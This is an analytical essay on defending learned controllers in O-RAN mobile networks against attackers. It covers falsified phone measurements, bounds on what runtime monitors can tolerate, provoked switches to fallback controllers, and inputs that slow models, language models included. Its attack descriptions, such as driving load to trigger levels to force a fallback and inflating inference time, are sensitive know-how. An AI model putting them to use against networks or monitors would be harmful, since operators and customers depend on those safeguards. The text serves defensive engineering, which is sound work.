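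Mobile networks are exposed to manipulation because their controllers use measurements from customers' phones. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (2026), a survey of data in O-RAN networks, suggests screening measurements for unusual values before a controller uses them. Encrypting the link between the controller and the radio equipment also helps, but it adds 57 bytes to each packet and increases delay, according to *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (2026). Neither defence stops someone from using a phone to create a condition deliberately and then report it truthfully.

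In October 2026, Yasser Al-Eryani worked out when a monitor can cope with corrupted measurements, in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*. The model is a group of radio cells. Its state x records how far each cell's load is from its target, where 1 means overload. From one step to the next,

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + w(k),

where A describes how load fades and spills into neighbouring cells, B describes the effect of the controller's actions u, and w is random disturbance. The monitor can't see x directly. It sees the readings

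y(k) = C x(k) + v(k) + a(k),

where C describes what each sensor measures, v is noise, and a is whatever the attacker adds. The attacker can change up to q readings by any amount, and can also influence the learned controller.

With no noise and instant switching, a monitor that waits until the load leaves a set trigger range can guarantee safety if and only if the remaining readings still determine the state after any 2q are removed. The "only if" part also assumes that the learned controller can push the cells into the state the attacker wants to hide.

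A simple case shows why the number is 2q rather than q. If three sensors measure the same load and at most one is corrupt, any two that agree must be right. If only two sensors measure it and they disagree, either could be the corrupt one. Tolerating one corrupt reading therefore takes three sensors, so that one remains after removing any two. In the full model, the monitor can also use past readings and readings from neighbouring cells.

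The monitor only has to determine whether the network is safe, so it doesn't always need the whole state. Al-Eryani simulated a ring of six cells with six readings derived from phones and two counters inside the base stations. The monitor could tolerate one corrupt reading if safety depended on every cell, two if it depended on one particular cell, and three if it depended only on the total load.

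The base station counters matter most, because a phone can raise them by sending real traffic but can't forge them. With a third counter, the counters alone determined the state of all six cells, so the monitor could tolerate corruption of all six phone readings. Two adjacent counters worked better than two far apart on this ring, but the reverse may be true elsewhere, so an operator has to calculate the best positions for its own network.

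When the attacker controls more readings than the monitor can tolerate, several states are consistent with the readings it receives. The table shows how different monitors handled an attack on two readings when the network could tolerate only one.

| When the monitor switches to the fallback | Step at which it switched | Highest load deviation (overload is 1) |
|---|---|---|
| When one state that fits the readings, chosen by the attacker, looks dangerous | Never | 52.9 |
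| When a least-squares estimate from all the readings looks dangerous | 14 | 0.77 |
| As soon as the readings are ambiguous | 5 | 0.23 |
| When any state that fits the readings looks dangerous | 13 | 0.58 |

The first monitor's estimate of the load fell below 0.1 while the real load grew out of control. The fourth monitor is the best of the four in principle. Without noise, the states it checks always include the true one, so it can't miss a real danger, and it leaves the learned controller in charge for longer than the third does. But it must allow for the time it takes to collect its readings. A version without this allowance switched at step 18, two steps after the cells became unsafe.

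With noise of at most v̄ over the period the monitor examines, this monitor remains safe, but it can avoid needless switches only if

γ ≥ 2v̄ / (τ − τ₀).

Here γ measures how clearly a change that affects safety shows up in the readings that remain after any 2q are removed. The monitor switches at load τ, and τ₀ is the load up to which the learned controller should be free to operate. In the example, γ is 0.913, τ is 0.30 and τ₀ is 0.20, so the monitor can tolerate noise of up to about 0.046. With more noise, it may switch off a controller that is well within its permitted range.

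These results come from simplified equations and small simulations, and the method used to reconstruct the state is too slow for a near-real-time controller. The attack also requires precise knowledge of the network. When the attacker's model was off by 1%, the tampering became detectable in 92% of trials.

In practice, I think the monitor still needs enough measurements that an attacker can't reach. Ciena's independent data collectors are a step toward this. A monitor that only compares what several AI agents report has no such measurements. When Al-Eryani tested one, no agent's trust score fell below 0.48 while the network became unsafe, because every agent accurately reported what the corrupted data showed. The monitor did catch an agent that was simply wrong, lowering that agent's score from 1.00 to 0.02.

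Independent data cost money to collect and may add little. *Cross-Layer Intrusion Detection in 5G O-RAN* (2026) tested attack detectors on radio measurements alone and then with records of network traffic added. With the traffic records, the share of attacks detected rose from 75.3% to 77.9% for one model and from 68.8% to 77.9% for another.

### Provoked trips

An attacker can force a switch even with the best monitor in the table by driving the load to the trigger level. The attacker may want this switch if, for example, the fallback is a cruder traffic filter that makes the next attack easier. Sending unusual but harmless traffic until a novelty detector flags too many decisions may also be enough. The selector in Nokia's claims acts on an external alarm without checking it, which gives an attacker an even more direct way to force the switch.

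Some sensible precautions against accidental faults make this worse. I suggested earlier that after a third trip in a day, the fallback could stay in control until an engineer finds the cause. An attacker would then need to provoke only three trips to keep the fallback in control all night. Capping the number of trips would prevent this, but it would also leave a faulty model in control once the cap was reached.

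Limiting how much each outside party can contribute to a trip is safer. If the monitor trips at seven flags in a batch but counts at most two from any one client, it takes at least four clients acting together to cause a trip. The limit also makes the monitor slow to detect a fault that affects only one large client. The operator can cover that case by keeping a separate count for each client and moving only the affected client to the fallback.

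Per-client limits fail if one person can open many accounts. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which small devices send difficult inputs to a shared server. Limits on each sender did not stop a flood from false identities, so the designers added a combined limit on all unverified senders. The 99th-percentile delay for legitimate requests fell from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. But the system rejected 52.1% of legitimate unverified requests, up from 2.8%, and overall accuracy fell from 89.7% to 85.5% because the rejected requests went to a simpler model.

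An operator can also exempt trusted traffic. In *Safeguard*, Lyu, Yu and Catudal (2026) built a small test network in which an automated system for blocking suspicious senders wrongly blocked a legitimate computer. To the customer, this is the same as a successful attack. When they exempted computers that had connected to a known-good service, the system no longer blocked the legitimate computer. This is weak evidence because the "learned" classifier was a set of handwritten rules that they had deliberately made too strict. The exemption also protects any attacker who can make the approved connection, though requiring a certificate would make that harder.

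Another defence is a stronger fallback, since an attacker gains little by provoking a trip if the fallback does nearly as well as the model. Al-Eryani also simulated an attacker who created real extra load without falsifying anything. The monitor switched correctly, and the fallback kept the network safe with two extra sessions per period but not with five. Better monitoring would not help in the five-session case, so the operator needs more capacity or a fallback that can shed more load.

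### Inputs that slow a model

An attacker can also try to make the controller exceed its time limit. Some models need more computation for some inputs than for others, so a carefully chosen input can slow them down without changing their answer. Gu and colleagues review research on these attacks for vision systems, language models, and networks that adjust their computation to the input. In one experiment on an object detector, the attack raised the number of candidate objects from 101 to about 19,000 and the total processing time from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds.

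The total rose far less than the number of candidates because only part of the work depends on it. If a fraction f of the normal time goes to the stage under attack, and that stage becomes A times slower, the whole decision becomes

1 + f(A − 1)

times slower. Suppose a network decision takes 40 milliseconds, of which the model uses 4, and the budget is 50. The attacker has to slow the model by a factor of more than 3.5 to cause a deadline miss. That assumes an empty queue, so a smaller slowdown may be enough at busy times.

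Such attacks are often less effective outside the laboratory. Gu and colleagues describe an independent test of four attacks on object detectors, in which the attacks did not transfer to other versions or sizes of the same model. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) reports that most attacks that make a language model write longer answers work poorly against production systems, though it also presents an attack on the software that schedules requests.

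The survey does not set out to cover network controllers. Controllers built on small neural networks with a fixed amount of arithmetic are probably much less exposed than those built on language models. The closest evidence from a network is *From Description to Detection* (2025), which tested a language model that looks for attacks in O-RAN signalling. Asking the model to explain its answers raised the average time for 20 suspicious cases from 0.05 to 0.7 seconds. Nobody was trying to slow the model down, but the result shows that the content of network traffic can determine how long such a component takes.

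Detecting malicious inputs is unreliable. One attack on reasoning models evaded each of three detection methods more than 98% of the time. A hard cap on computation works without detection, provided it applies before the step that takes the most computation. Gu and colleagues report that a defence built around such caps reduced missed deadlines from 100% to 0.7% during an attack on a vision system that tracks moving objects, while adding about a millisecond per frame. The defence did not restore tracking accuracy, and its most aggressive settings cut a standard accuracy score on normal video from 57 to 15.

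A cap on computing time has a similar drawback in a network, because legitimate requests that are hard to decide also get the default answer. A time check also can't detect every form of extra work. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) studies inputs that make spiking neural networks use more energy while the answer stays the same and any extra delay stays below a set threshold. A battery-powered controller would need a separate limit on energy.

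The operator also has to decide whether a request that hits the cap counts as a deadline miss. Counting it lets an attacker provoke a trip with slow inputs, but if it isn't counted, a model that has become slow for everyone may never cause a trip. Counting these requests by client separates the two cases, since a fault in the model usually affects many clients, while an attacker with a few accounts affects only those accounts.
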